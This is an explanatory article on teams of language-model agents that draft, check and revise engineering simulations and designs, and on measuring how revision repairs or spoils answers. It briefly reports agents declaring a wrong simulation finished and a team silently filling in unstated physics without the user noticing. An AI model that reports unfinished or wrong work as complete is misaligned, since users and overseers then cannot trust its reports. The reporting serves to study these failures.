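# Teams of AI agents that check and refine each other's engineering work: how their self-correction is measured and how it fails

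## What a team of refining agents is

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large amount of text how to continue a piece of writing. It continues a question with an answer, and it can continue a description of a calculation with a program that performs it. An agent is a language model with a role, instructions and often tools, which acts over several steps instead of replying once. Since 2023 researchers have built teams of these agents for structural analysis, simulation and design. The teams work in a refinement loop, in which one agent drafts a solution, others run it or look for faults, and the draft goes back for revision until a stopping rule ends the work. A critic is an agent that judges another agent's work and says what to change.

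A role is only a few lines of text in which the developer tells the model, for example, that it is the team's scientist and must not write code. The software puts these lines before everything else the model reads. Several agents in a team are therefore often the same model with different instructions. A tool is an ordinary program, such as a Python interpreter or a structural solver. The model writes a request, the software carries it out, and the result comes back as text or an image. Agents need shared memory because a model retains nothing between calls, so the software keeps a common record and copies the relevant parts into each agent's input. In the team that Park and Chung (2026) built to design loaded beams, described in *Self-Refining Topology Optimization via an LLM-Based Multi-Agent Framework*, the record includes the problem statement, the code and the critic's previous verdict.

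One reason to use a team is that long tasks give an agent many chances to make mistakes, which something then has to catch. According to *A Novel Multi-Agent Architecture to Reduce Hallucinations of Large Language Models* (2026), a realistic structural model often takes hundreds to thousands of steps to build, and even a minor error can compromise safety. If an agent gets each step right 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes a thousand steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time.

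### One loop on a loaded beam

Finite element analysis divides a structure into many small pieces, called elements, which meet at points called nodes. A simple formula approximates how each element deforms. The computer combines these formulas into one large system of equations, solves it for the movement of every node, and calculates the stresses and support forces from those movements.

Suppose a user has a steel beam 10 metres long, supported at each end, with a load of 10 kilonewtons (roughly the weight of a tonne) 3 metres from the left end. The user wants to know the force on each support and how far the beam sags. A planner agent specifies the problem by listing the beam's length, its two supports, the size and position of the load, the stiffness of steel, and the quantities to report. A coder agent writes a finite element program from that plan. An executor, which is often plain software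 with no language model, runs the program.

The first run crashes because the program uses the stiffness of steel without defining it. The executor returns the error message, and the coder adds the missing line. The second run finishes and reports an upward force of 5 kilonewtons at each support. The two forces add up to the load, as they must, but the critic objects. The load has a turning effect of 10 × 3 = 30 kilonewton-metres about the left support. The right support is 10 metres from the left one, so it must push up with 3 kilonewtons, not the 5 the program reported. The coder finds that the program put the load at the middle of the beam and moves it. The forces are now 7 kilonewtons at the left support and 3 at the right, so the critic approves and the loop stops.

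The beam example is invented, but both kinds of mistake do happen. *A Large Language Model-Empowered Agent for Reliable and Robust Structural Analysis* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) shows a model splitting a load equally between two supports when the load was directly over one of them.

A refining loop can stop when a critic approves the work, after a fixed number of rounds, or when the work passes a set of tests. A critic's approval means only that it has no further objections, so the work may still be wrong.

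### Where the correction comes from

In their survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe self-correction as often having three stages: a first response, feedback on it, and a refined response. They identify feedback as the bottleneck. In an engineering team, this feedback can come from the model reviewing its own work, from running the work, or from another agent.

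In intrinsic self-correction, a model rereads and revises its draft with no new information from tools, tests or other models. This needs few resources and no equipment, but the survey found no reliable evidence that it works on general tasks.

Execution feedback is the output from running the work, such as error messages, solver logs, test results and plots. It is useful because it does not depend on the model's opinion. An undefined stiffness stops the program even if the coder believes the code is correct. But a solver will still produce a solution when a load is in the wrong place, and the clean run can then be mistaken for evidence that the model is correct.

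Another agent acting as a critic can catch such errors, because it can compare the result with the request and with basic mechanics. The critic adds less if it runs on the same model as the coder and sees only the same draft. Its review is then close to the coder rechecking its own work, and it may well miss the same errors. A critic that also reads the solver's output, or computes the support forces by a separate method, has new information to check the draft against.

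An experiment by Liu and colleagues gives an idea of how much a tool helps a model before any refinement loop begins. They had Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, calculate the support forces in eight beam problems. They moved the load along the beam in one-metre steps and ran the model 500 times at each position. A run counted as correct if it got the forces right, including their direction. Answering in plain text, the model averaged 87.1% for a single point load on a beam with a support at each end. The average fell to 75.8% when a load spread along the whole beam was added. With the same combination of loads on a beam that overhung its support, accuracy fell below 10% at some positions. The researchers then had the same model write code for OpenSeesPy, a finite element library, and ran the code automatically, which raised accuracy above 99%.

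Not all of that gain comes from the solver. The prompt for the coding version also contained a complete worked example and samples of the library's functions, and when the researchers removed parts of the prompt in turn, they found that these examples mattered most. The gain also came without a critic or any revision, so a good part of the apparent benefit of a team may come from giving the arithmetic to a program made for it.

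### Solving the equations right, and solving the right equations

In engineering, verification and validation are different checks on a simulation. Verification means checking whether the computer solved the stated equations correctly. Validation means checking how accurately the model represents the real world for its intended use, or whether one is "solving the right equations", a phrase that the NPARC Alliance's *Validation Assessment* repeats. The Alliance's *Glossary of Verification and Validation Terms*, written for fluid-flow simulation, notes that most dictionaries give the two words the same meaning and that even technical staff commonly use them that way.

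The critic was doing verification when it objected to the 5-kilonewton answer, because it found that the program did not put the load at 3 metres as the plan specified. Suppose a builder has set both ends of the real beam firmly in concrete, but the program assumes they rest on supports. The program would still solve its equations correctly, but the real beam would sag only about a fifth as much as predicted, and rereading the code would not reveal the discrepancy.

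The NPARC Alliance adds that one can validate a code only for the range of applications for which experimental data exist. Agents can usefully question an assumption or notice that a result is physically absurd, but they cannot validate without measurements. Park and Chung call one of their agents the Validator, but it does not validate in this sense because it has no test data from a real beam. It compares the problem statement with the user's request and checks numerical settings.

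### Ways to organise a team

The loop on the beam is role-based, meaning that each agent does its own part of the job and passes the work to the next, or sometimes back. *A Lightweight Large Language Model-Based Multi-Agent System for 2D Frame Structural Analysis* (2025) describes separate agents for analysing the problem, laying out the geometry, translating it into code, checking the model and applying the loads. This division lets each agent work from short, specific instructions, but an early mistake can carry through many later steps because each agent builds on what it receives.

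Another arrangement has several agents solve the whole problem without seeing each other's work, then compares their answers. *An N-Plus-1 GPT Agency for Critical Solution of Mechanical Engineering Analysis Problems* (2025) is named for the N agents that solve the problem and the one more that compares their answers. Agreement among the solving agents is evidence that their answer is correct, provided that they do not all make the same mistake for the same reason.

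In a debate, agents see each other's answers and reasons and revise their own over several rounds. An agent can persuade the others whether its answer is right or wrong.

Many real systems mix these arrangements, but it helps to track which agents have seen each other's answers. Two matching answers are stronger evidence of correctness when the agents worked separately than when they had just read each other's answers.

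### From second drafts to finite element teams

The refinement loop took its present form in 2023, first outside engineering. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) had a single model write a draft, comment on it and revise it, for at most four rounds. The gains were large on tasks where quality is a matter of style, but there were almost none on mathematics. In 94% of the mathematics cases, the model commented that everything looked good, which left it with no errors to correct when it revised.

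Shinn, Cassano and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, added an outside signal and a memory. An actor attempts the task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and a third component turns the score into a short written lesson. The lesson goes into a memory that usually holds at most three, and the actor reads the stored lessons before trying again. The loop ends when the evaluator passes the work or the trials run out. On HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python programming problems, this method reached 91%, against 80% for GPT-4 in one attempt, measured by whether the submitted program passed the benchmark's tests. The agent got its feedback from unit tests it wrote itself, so it had no access to the answers. The paper's experiment on general-knowledge questions is weaker evidence, because between trials the agent was told whether its answer matched the reference answer, which an engineer with an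 unsolved problem doesn't have.

Later the same year, *MechAgents* (Ni and Buehler, 2023) applied such loops to finite element work. All its agents ran on GPT-4. In the smaller team, one agent wrote code for FEniCS, a finite element library, and the other ran it and returned the outcome. When asked to model the stretching of a square elastic plate, the team first produced a program that lacked the material constants, then used the error messages to fix it in two rounds. It then handled a finer mesh and a plate with a hole. When the team was next asked for the shear stress, its program instead computed the von Mises stress, which combines all the stress components into one number. The program ran without error and the agent declared the task finished. The team corrected the mistake only after a human gave it a hint.

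A harder task showed the same weakness more plainly. The researchers described a copper plate with a hole in the middle, one edge held still and the opposite edge pulled out by 2 centimetres, and asked for the total force on the pulled edge. The two-agent team left out the hole, reported a force of zero, and explained why zero was to be expected. A larger team then tried the same task. It had a planner, a scientist, an engineer to write the code, an executor, a critic, and a manager to choose who spoke next. The critic noticed that the hole was missing. When this team's program also returned zero, the critic called the figure doubtful and suggested two possible causes. One of them, that the program had not marked the pulled edge correctly, was right. After the repair, the program returned a force of about 2.05 billion newtons, which the critic found reasonable.

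The result is correct as an exercise in elasticity, but not as a statement about copper. The model gives no thickness, so the figure is for a plate one metre thick, and the average stress on the edge is about 2 gigapascals. Copper yields at a few hundred megapascals at most, so a real plate would have stretched permanently long before the edge had moved 2 centimetres. The team solved the elastic equations correctly and verified the solution, but no agent objected that those equations don't apply at this stress.

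Ni and Buehler attribute the larger team's success to its organisation, since both teams used the same model. They may be right, but they report individual conversations and no success rates, and one conversation per team is not enough to separate the effect of a critic from luck. The transcripts do show that a critic can catch an error that produces no error message.

In newer work, Park and Chung ran their team ten times on each of three design problems, with several OpenAI models in the different roles, and compared it with a single pass by GPT-5.4 Thinking. A trial succeeded if the optimisation settled on a valid design that matched the request. On the hardest problem, an L-shaped beam whose inner corner concentrates stress, the team succeeded in eight trials and the single pass in one. The team needed between two and twelve rounds of refinement. Ten trials is a small sample, but a gap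 this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

### Finding an error and fixing it

All these loops rely on finding errors and correcting them. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues measured the two abilities separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023). They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to puzzles such as sorting words and keeping track of shuffled objects. They marked the first wrong step, if any, in each solution, mostly using human annotators, who agreed almost perfectly. Then they asked five models to find that step or say there was none. The best, GPT-4, was right 52.87% of the time.

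The models were better at fixing mistakes than at finding them. The researchers told PaLM 2 where the first mistake was and had it redo the solution from that step. Between 18% and 44% of the wrong answers became right, depending on the puzzle. When they pointed to a random step instead, the range was 5% to 22%, so a second attempt explains only part of the gain, and much of it came from knowing the location. The puzzles are artificial, and newer models have long since overtaken these five, so the 52.87% is a poor guide to how a critic performs in 2026. The distinction between finding and fixing mistakes remains more relevant. An error message shows the coder where to look, but a vague objection leaves the coder to find the mistake, which is the harder part.

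Even with the location known, revision made between 7% and 11% of the correct answers wrong on four of the five puzzles. For the shuffled objects, Tyen and colleagues calculate that a model that starts at 50% accuracy would rise to 68.6%, while one that starts at 99% would fall to 92.8%. It is often unclear whether an engineering draft is weak enough to gain from revision or strong enough to be harmed by it, so the practical question is when a further check makes the work more reliable.

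## Measuring one round of revision: answers repaired and answers spoiled

A team's accuracy can stay almost the same through a round of revision because the review neither repaired nor spoiled any answers, or because it repaired about as many as it spoiled. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) had language models review their own solutions to GSM8K, a benchmark with 1,319 test problems in school arithmetic, and compared the answers one by one. OLMo-3-7B had 533 right answers both before and after the review, and no answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Phi-4-reasoning-plus went from 1,220 right answers to 1,216, because the review repaired 27 wrong answers and spoiled 31 right ones. The review was wasted effort for OLMo, but it could have some value for Phi if one could keep the repairs and block the damage.

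### Four outcomes instead of two percentages

To see the difference, one has to score the same tasks before and after the revision, by the same rule, and sort each task into one of four cells. These are Phi's:

| | Right after revision | Wrong after revision |
|---|---|---|
| **Right before** | 1,189 stayed right | 31 spoiled |
| **Wrong before** | 27 repaired | 72 stayed wrong |

The correction rate, c, is the share of initially wrong answers that the round makes right, here 27 out of 99, or 27.3%. The corruption rate, γ (gamma), is the share of initially right answers that the round makes wrong, here 31 out of 1,220, or 2.5%. Although c is much higher than γ, the round spoiled more answers than it repaired because far more answers were right to begin with.

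Let p₀ be the share of right answers before the round and p₁ the share after it. The wrong answers make up a share 1 − p₀, and the round repairs a fraction c of them. It also spoils a fraction γ of the answers that were right. The change in accuracy is therefore

p₁ − p₀ = (1 − p₀)c − p₀γ

This is bookkeeping and not a theory of how models behave, as Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, points out. It holds exactly for any set of tasks that someone has scored twice. Revision pays when the first term is larger than the second, which gives the break-even condition

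c > γ × p₀/(1 − p₀)

Solving for the starting accuracy, p₀, shows that revision helps if p₀ is below c/(c + γ) and does harm if it is above.

A team whose revision repairs 40% of wrong answers and spoils 10% of right ones breaks even at a starting accuracy of 0.40/(0.40 + 0.10) = 80%. If it starts at 50%, it gains 0.5 × 0.40 = 20 points and loses 0.5 × 0.10 = 5, so it rises to 65%. If it starts at 85%, it has few wrong answers to repair, so it gains only 0.15 × 0.40 = 6 points, loses 0.85 × 0.10 = 8.5, and falls to 82.5%. Phi started at 92.5%, above its break-even point of 91.5%.

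The condition is harder to meet when starting accuracy is high. At a starting accuracy of 75%, c has to be more than 3 times γ. At 95%, it has to be more than 19 times γ, and since c can't exceed 100%, any corruption rate above about 5.3% guarantees that revision lowers accuracy.

### The same two models in opposite roles

Reitich applied this accounting to two open-weight models, Llama 3.2 and Mistral, using 500 arithmetic problems. One model, the helper, wrote a worked solution. The other, the solver, answered the same problem with that solution in its input. Reitich compared this answer with the one the solver had given on its own, then swapped the models' roles.

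| Solver | Helper | Repaired | Spoiled | c | γ | Alone | With helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | Mistral | 32 of 81 | 114 of 419 | 39.5% | 27.2% | 83.8% | 67.4% |
| Mistral | Llama 3.2 | 263 of 327 | 10 of 173 | 80.4% | 5.8% | 34.6% | 85.2% |

Llama 3.2 started far above its break-even point of 59% and lost 16 points, while Mistral started far below its break-even point of 93% and gained 50. Their starting points explain only part of the difference, because the rates at which answers were repaired and spoiled also changed. These rates therefore describe a particular operation, with its instructions and inputs, on a particular set of tasks, rather than the model in general.

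I would not count the second row as a strong argument for teamwork. Llama 3.2, the better member of the pair, solved 83.8% of the same problems alone, and the pair solved only seven more out of 500. Mistral could have made nearly all of its gain by copying Llama's answers.

The helper did clearer damage in a test on programs. Llama 3.2 wrote one program for each of 960 short Python tasks, and 357 of the programs passed their unit tests. Reitich then had Llama 3.2 revise those 357 twice, once from the task and program alone and once with extra material that Mistral had produced. The plain revision broke 28 programs (7.8%), while the revision with Mistral's material broke 100 (28.0%). Eighty-three programs failed only with Mistral's material, and 11 failed only without it. Because all 357 programs had originally passed, the test measures only corruption. Mistral's material might have helped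 repair some of the 603 programs that had failed, but to make up for the extra damage, revision with it would have had to repair 72 more of them (about 12% of the 603) than plain revision did.

The order of the inputs can also shift the rates. In a test by Reitich, Llama 3.2 wrote four answers to each of 200 GSM8K problems, and Qwen 2.5 picked one. Llama's first answer counted as the draft. With the draft listed first, the corruption rate was 1.7% and the correction rate was 25.5%. When Reitich shuffled the same four answers, the rates rose to 8.4% and 34.9%. Qwen still picked whichever answer was listed first in 67.5% of cases, so part of the low corruption rate in the original order came from its preference for the first position.

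The rates also depend on the mix of tasks. Reitich's arithmetic problems came in five depths of nesting, and the rates differed between depths. A single pair of rates, measured on two batches of problems with Llama 3.2 as the helper, predicted Mistral's accuracy on a third batch with an average error of 0.8 points. When Reitich reweighted the third batch so that only one depth counted, the average error grew to 7.1 points. Using separate rates for each depth roughly halved that error. An engineering team should likewise expect larger errors if it measures its rates on simple beams and applies them to multi-storey frames.

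### What a before-and-after figure leaves open

The best-known evidence against self-correction, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), reports only the accuracy before and after a single round of revision. Models answered a question, reviewed their answer, and then answered again in light of the review. On 200 GSM8K problems, GPT-4 went from 191 right answers to 183 after one round and 178 after two. Llama-2's accuracy fell from 62.0% to 36.5% over two rounds, and rewording the request for a review did not produce a gain for either Llama-2 or GPT-4-Turbo. The paper separates repaired from spoiled answers only for the two rounds combined. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer 74.7% of the time, and when it changed its answer, it spoiled a right one more often than it repaired a wrong one.

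Reitich used GPT-4's totals to estimate how many answers the first round repaired and spoiled. The round spoiled eight more answers than it repaired, and only nine were wrong at the start, so it repaired between 0 and 9 and spoiled between 8 and 17. The corruption rate is therefore between 4% and 9%, but the correction rate could be anything from 0 to 100%.

Huang and colleagues also ran a version in which they used the answer key to stop revision once an answer was right. GPT-4 rose to 195 correct answers. Since it could not spoil any right answers, it must have repaired exactly four of the nine wrong ones. Much of the earlier optimism about self-correction rested on this kind of help. On CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.7% with the help and fell to 38.1% after one round without it.

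The same thing can happen unintentionally in engineering. If a loop stops as soon as a program passes its tests, and researchers then score the result with those same tests, the measured corruption rate must be zero because no passing program is ever revised. The tests do protect good work, but only against the faults they cover.

### Scoring a critic that only gives verdicts

A critic that approves or rejects designs without changing them has no correction or corruption rate. Its performance is described by its false acceptance and false rejection rates. Suppose it reviews 100 designs, of which 80 are sound, and rejects 15 of the 20 faulty designs and 8 of the 80 sound ones. Its false acceptance rate is 5 out of 20, or 25%, and its false rejection rate is 8 out of 80, or 10%. Its approval rate is 77%, but accuracy remains 80% because the critic changed none of the designs.

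These rates affect c and γ once somebody acts on the verdicts. If only rejected designs go back to the designer, who repairs 60% of the faulty ones and spoils 30% of the sound ones, then c is 0.75 × 0.60 = 45% and γ is 0.10 × 0.30 = 3%. The team's accuracy then rises from 80% to 86.6%. A more lenient critic lowers both c and γ because it sends back fewer designs of either kind.

A critic's skill at spotting errors is not enough to predict the correction rate. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) compared three models on 500 harder GSM8K-style problems each. GPT-3.5 recognised 81.5% of its wrong answers as wrong but repaired only 26.8% of them. A Claude model recognised 10.1% of its wrong answers and repaired 29%. Presumably a model can reach the right answer by solving the problem again, without having noticed its error.

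### More than one round

If c and γ stay the same from round to round, the accuracy after each round follows from the accuracy before it:

p₁ = c + (1 − c − γ)p₀

Repeated rounds of revision move accuracy towards the break-even point, c/(c + γ), whatever the quality of the first draft. Each round multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − c − γ. With c = 0.40 and γ = 0.10, the limit is 80% and the distance halves each time. A team that starts at 50% rises to 65%, 72.5% and 76.3%, while one that starts at 85% falls to 82.5% and 81.3%.

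Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived this formula and tested it with eight models on eight benchmarks. They measured the rates in a single round, used them to predict accuracy in later rounds, and compared the predictions with five actual rounds. For Llama-3 8B, the predictions were close to the measured accuracy, and both rates stayed nearly constant. They also set the starting accuracy to values from 0 to 100%. On each of the three benchmarks they tried, accuracy moved to the same end point regardless of where it started. If a perfect check protects every right answer, γ is zero and the predicted accuracy approaches 100%, however small c is.

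The same arithmetic can support running many rounds of revision. *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* (2025) argues that even a weak model will end up right more often than wrong if it runs long enough and each round is more likely to repair a wrong answer than to spoil a right one. This is correct if those two rates stay constant, and it is useful for problems that a model almost never solves at the first attempt. But being right more often than wrong is a low standard for a structure, and a team whose accuracy is already above its long-run level would become less accurate by continuing.

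If the correction and corruption rates are constant, one can estimate both from Huang and colleagues' GPT-4 totals. The number of correct answers fell by eight and then by five, which fits a correction rate of about 32% and a corruption rate of about 6%, with accuracy approaching 85%. This estimate is fragile because it depends on a handful of answers. No pair of constant rates fits GPT-4-Turbo's results on the same benchmark, 91.5%, 88.0% and 90.0%, although the recovery amounts to four problems out of 200 and may be chance.

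The rates are likely to change from round to round in an engineering loop, because the easy errors are repaired first. Suppose that there are 100 wrong drafts, and that a round repairs 80% of the errors in 50 of them and never repairs the other 50. The first round repairs 40 drafts, so c, the share of wrong drafts repaired, is 40%. The second round starts with 60 wrong drafts, only 10 of them repairable, and repairs 8. That lowers c to 13%, although the agents work exactly as before.

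The feedback also changes between rounds. In the beam example, the first revision had an error message to address, and the second had only the critic's objection. Yang and colleagues gave the model only its latest answer in each round, whereas an engineering team usually keeps a record of earlier drafts and criticisms. That record could help the agents avoid repeating a mistake, or it could keep them committed to a wrong idea.

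When different agents act in turn, each revision step has its own rates of repairing and spoiling answers. Reitich tested whether these rates can be combined across steps. Mistral answered, then answered again when given Llama 3.2's solution, and then Qwen 2.5 checked the result and replaced any answer it judged wrong. Reitich used rates measured on two batches of problems to predict the final accuracy on a third. For small systems of equations, the prediction was off by 12 points when the rates were pooled over all problem types, and by less than 2 points when each type had its own rates.

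Answers can keep changing even when accuracy is steady. At the 80% limit in the example above, every round still repairs 8 answers in 100 and spoils 8 others, so whether a particular design is right depends partly on when the loop stops. *CyberCorrect* (2026) proposes reporting rates of convergence, overshoot and oscillation alongside final accuracy, which would help to reveal these changes.

Liu and Meng (2026), in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, used the two-rate model to decide when to iterate. They tested seven models on two mathematics benchmarks and one of commonsense questions. Only o3-mini (up 3.4 points), Claude Opus 4.6 (up 0.6) and o4-mini (no change) avoided a loss, and all three had corruption rates below 0.5%. The other four, including GPT-5, got worse. Even a small corruption rate matters when starting accuracy is high. At a starting accuracy of 95%, a model with a corruption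 rate of 0.5% must correct 9.5% of its wrong answers to break even, and one with a corruption rate of 2% must correct 38%.

Liu and Meng then told GPT-4o-mini to verify its answer before changing anything. Its corruption rate fell from 2% to zero, and a 6.2-point loss in accuracy became a 0.2-point gain. A 2% corruption rate can lower accuracy by at most 2 points in one round, so the original loss must have built up over several rounds. With the new instruction, the model stopped spoiling correct answers but repaired hardly any wrong ones, so the two problems may need different remedies.

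### Where revision starts to do harm

Two studies report both rates for a range of methods or models, which is enough to calculate the break-even points. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses a benchmark called CorrectBench, and the two methods with published rates ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With CoVe, the model writes questions that would test its draft, answers them and revises. With RARR, it searches for outside evidence before revising. The other rows of the table come from Zhang, who studied 29 open-weight models without any outside information. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage. In Corr2Cause, the model judges whether a set of correlations supports a causal claim.

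| Model | Task | c | γ | Accuracy before | Harmful above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with CoVe | three benchmarks | 40.8% | 7.5% | – | 84.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with RARR | three benchmarks | 47.1% | 4.5% | – | 91.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 35.0% | 19.1% | 17.4% | 64.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | GSM8K | 48.1% | 4.2% | 79.5% | 92.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | BoolQ | 35.0% | 5.4% | 89.3% | 86.5% |
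| Olmo-3.1-32B | BoolQ | 20.7% | 1.4% | 85.8% | 93.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Corr2Cause | 40.1% | 3.3% | 66.6% | 92.3% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | Corr2Cause | 26.5% | 3.4% | 64.2% | 88.6% |

The two Llama models each repaired 35% of their wrong answers. The smaller one spoiled right answers more than three times as often as the larger one, but its accuracy still rose 25.5 points because it started with many more wrong answers. The larger one's accuracy fell 1.1 points. Olmo had the lowest correction rate in the table but still gained accuracy because it kept nearly all its right answers. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and task in Zhang's study.

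Llama-3.1-8B's large gain is somewhat suspect because the same model scored 81.6% on GSM8K problems without any revision in CorrectBench. Its 17.4% in Zhang's study probably reflects how it had to produce its first answer more than its ability at arithmetic. Huang and colleagues had found that some reported gains from self-correction came from a poor first prompt and disappeared when that prompt contained the full instructions. If the rates in the table also held for a starting accuracy of 81.6%, revision would lower this model's accuracy.

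CorrectBench shows that a respectable method can do little more than break even. On AQUA, a set of algebra questions, CoVe's rates put the break-even point at 81.8%, and Claude's accuracy without revision was 81.3%. On HotpotQA, where the model has to combine several facts, the figures are 88.6% and 88.3%. CoVe would barely change Claude's accuracy on either set, but would add about 19 points on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions where Claude started at 32.3%. These calculations are rough because Tie and colleagues appear to have measured the rates on drafts from several models, not only Claude's.

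All the break-even points assume that c and γ would stay the same if the starting accuracy were higher, but a stronger model's remaining errors may be harder to repair. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, GPT-3.5 started at 66.4% and repaired 26.8% of its errors, while a DeepSeek model started at 94.0% and repaired 16.7%. The second figure is only 5 errors out of 30, so the comparison is suggestive at best. If the pattern is real, revision becomes harmful at lower starting accuracies than those in the table.

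The wording of the revision request also affects how many answers are repaired and how many are spoiled. Zhang gave 11 models five different instructions for revising the same BoolQ answers. All five lowered average accuracy. The neutral instruction lowered it the least, and those that pressed the model to change its answer spoiled more additional answers than they repaired.

A team might therefore try to revise only the drafts that need it. Zhang trained small classifiers to decide this from features of the first answer, such as the model's confidence. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising everything lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while selective revision raised it to 86.0%. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on Corr2Cause, revising everything raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but selective revision eliminated the entire gain. Zhang treats these results as exploratory, partly because the records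 do not show that every classifier was tested on fresh examples.

### What an engineering team has to log

A final success count, such as Park and Chung's eight trials in ten, is not enough to calculate either rate. The team has to keep every draft and score each one by a rule set in advance. For the beam, the rule might be that both support forces lie within 1% of a hand calculation. Under that rule, the answer fails both before and after the revision that fixed the crash, because the load was still in the wrong place. Recording the kind of error as well would show that the revision made progress.

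The scoring has to include drafts that the critic approved and the team never revised. Leaving them out excludes the errors that the critic missed and inflates the whole loop's correction rate. The critic's verdict needs its own column, separate from whether the draft was right. The check that produces the score should stay outside the loop so that the agents can't revise towards it.

Each entry should list the model version, the instructions, and everything the agent read, in order, because Reitich's tests show that extra material and reading order can both change the rates. It should also give the round number and type of task, so that readers can check whether a rate holds across rounds and kinds of structure.

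Getting enough tasks is the hardest part of measuring these rates. If a team spoils none of 30 correct drafts, its true corruption rate could still be around 10%. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 correct drafts with none spoiled. Measuring the correction rate requires wrong drafts, and a good team produces few of them. At a starting accuracy of 90%, 300 tasks yield only about 30.

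## Repairing simulations and designs: solver errors, then the finished result

A simulation team can catch an error in the problem specification, in the running code or in the finished result. In the beam example, the specification puts the load 3 metres from the left end, and an agent can compare that with the user's request before the coder writes the program. The agent can find a misplaced load or a missing stiffness this way, but not something the user never mentioned, such as the concrete around the ends of the real beam. Checking the specification also doesn't ensure that the coder will follow it.

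Once the code runs, error messages, warnings and the solver's convergence report can expose undefined variables, missing supports and unstable time steps, but a program that solves the wrong problem may still run cleanly. The numbers, plots and images in the finished result may reveal that kind of error if the agent knows what to look for. Wrong results often look reasonable, however, as in the beam example, where the two 5-kilonewton support forces did add up to the load.

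Repairing failed runs is still worthwhile. *CAX-Agent* (2026) tested it on 50 analyses written in APDL, the scripting language of the simulation program Ansys, running each one three times. Without any repair, 36 analyses completed in at least two of their three runs. Fixed repair rules raised the number to 40, and repairs led by a language model raised it to 47. All three remaining failures were in static structural analysis, the kind of problem in the beam example. These figures count completed runs, whether or not the results were right.

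### Requests that leave out the physics

Users often describe a simulation in a sentence and omit much of what a solver needs. In *A Self-Correcting Multi-Agent Framework for Language-Based Physics Simulation and Explanation*, Park, Moon and Ryu present MCP-SIM, a team of agents that handles such requests using GPT-4o and the finite element library FEniCS. The Input Clarifier fills in missing geometry, equations, materials and boundary conditions (how the object's edges are held or loaded). The Code Builder writes the program, and the Simulation Executor runs it and checks for crashes, diverging solutions and violated conservation laws. If there is a problem, the Error Diagnosis Agent reads the log and returns corrected code with an explanation. If the request itself is at fault, the Input Rewriter rewords it, for instance by adding a mesh resolution, and the process restarts at the Input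 Clarifier. After a successful run, the Mechanical Insight Agent writes a report explaining the simulation to the user.

The researchers describe this as a cycle of planning, acting, reflecting and revising. The agents never call each other. A controller chooses which one acts next, and all of them read and write a shared record of assumptions, programs, logs and diagnoses, so a new diagnosis can take earlier failed repairs into account. The instructions also contain more than thirty rules of thumb about meshes, time steps and solver settings. The researchers compiled these with help from three specialists in computational mechanics, so some of the agents' skill comes from those experts.

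The test had twelve tasks. Four were fully specified problems with one kind of physics, five left out something such as the geometry or the material, and three combined several difficulties and came from published problems without public code. GPT-4 solved six tasks when writing a program in one attempt. Adding the Input Clarifier raised this to eight, and adding the Error Diagnosis Agent raised it to ten. The full system, with the shared record and the controller, solved all twelve.

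This order makes sense, because a program can't be right if it lacks a boundary condition, and diagnosis only helps once there is something to run. But each addition accounts for only two tasks, and the paper gives one result per configuration. The last addition introduced both the record and the controller, so the result does not separate their effects. If the GPT-4 in the baseline was a different model from the team's GPT-4o, some of the first gain may have come from the change of model.

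Park and colleagues report that every simulation had a residual below 10⁻⁶. The residual measures how far the computed solution is from satisfying the equations, so a small one shows that the solver solved them. It would be just as small if the simulation put a beam's load in the wrong place, so it doesn't show that the simulation models the right problem.

The hardest task was a one-sentence request for crack propagation "in a square domain with a central circle", with no size, material, load or equations. MCP-SIM treated the circle as a hole, chose the material constants, and used a phase-field model, which represents a crack as a narrow band where a damage variable rises from 0 (intact) to 1 (broken). The first program had a syntax error, and the team went through ten repair cycles before the simulation converged. The paper also states that every task took at most five iterations, so it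 presumably counts individual repairs and full cycles differently.

The researchers call the result physically plausible and compared it with a simulation in Abaqus, a commercial finite element program. Both showed cracks growing symmetrically from the hole. This is decent evidence that the generated program handles the problem MCP-SIM chose, but weak evidence that MCP-SIM chose the right problem. A square fixed along the bottom and pulled up along the top has matching left and right halves, so almost any working fracture model would produce a symmetric crack. The force at which the crack starts would be a harder test, and it depends on material constants the user never gave.

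A single boundary condition can determine whether the square cracks. According to the paper's text, the clarifier held the base in place and left the other edges free, so nothing would pull on the square and it would not crack. In the caption to the fracture figure, however, the top edge is moved upward by 5%. Whichever is correct, a team of agents that fills in missing physics can turn a vague request into a very specific problem without the user noticing.

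"Physically plausible" therefore means that the result fits some reasonable reading of the request. Such a result is enough for a student who wants to see how a crack spreads, and MCP-SIM's reports are partly meant for teaching. But an engineer who needs to know whether a particular plate will break has to supply its dimensions, material and load.

An agent can instead ask the engineer for missing details. *MarkovSim* (Lei, Chen and Zhang, 2026) compares two responses to a request to simulate a cube under compression. A language model immediately wrote a 193-line program, assuming an edge of 10 millimetres, the stiffness of steel and a compression of half a millimetre. MarkovSim's first agent asked about the size, material, load, supports and desired output. This agent begins planning only after the engineer has confirmed the specification, and later agents can ask about details that emerge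 during the work.

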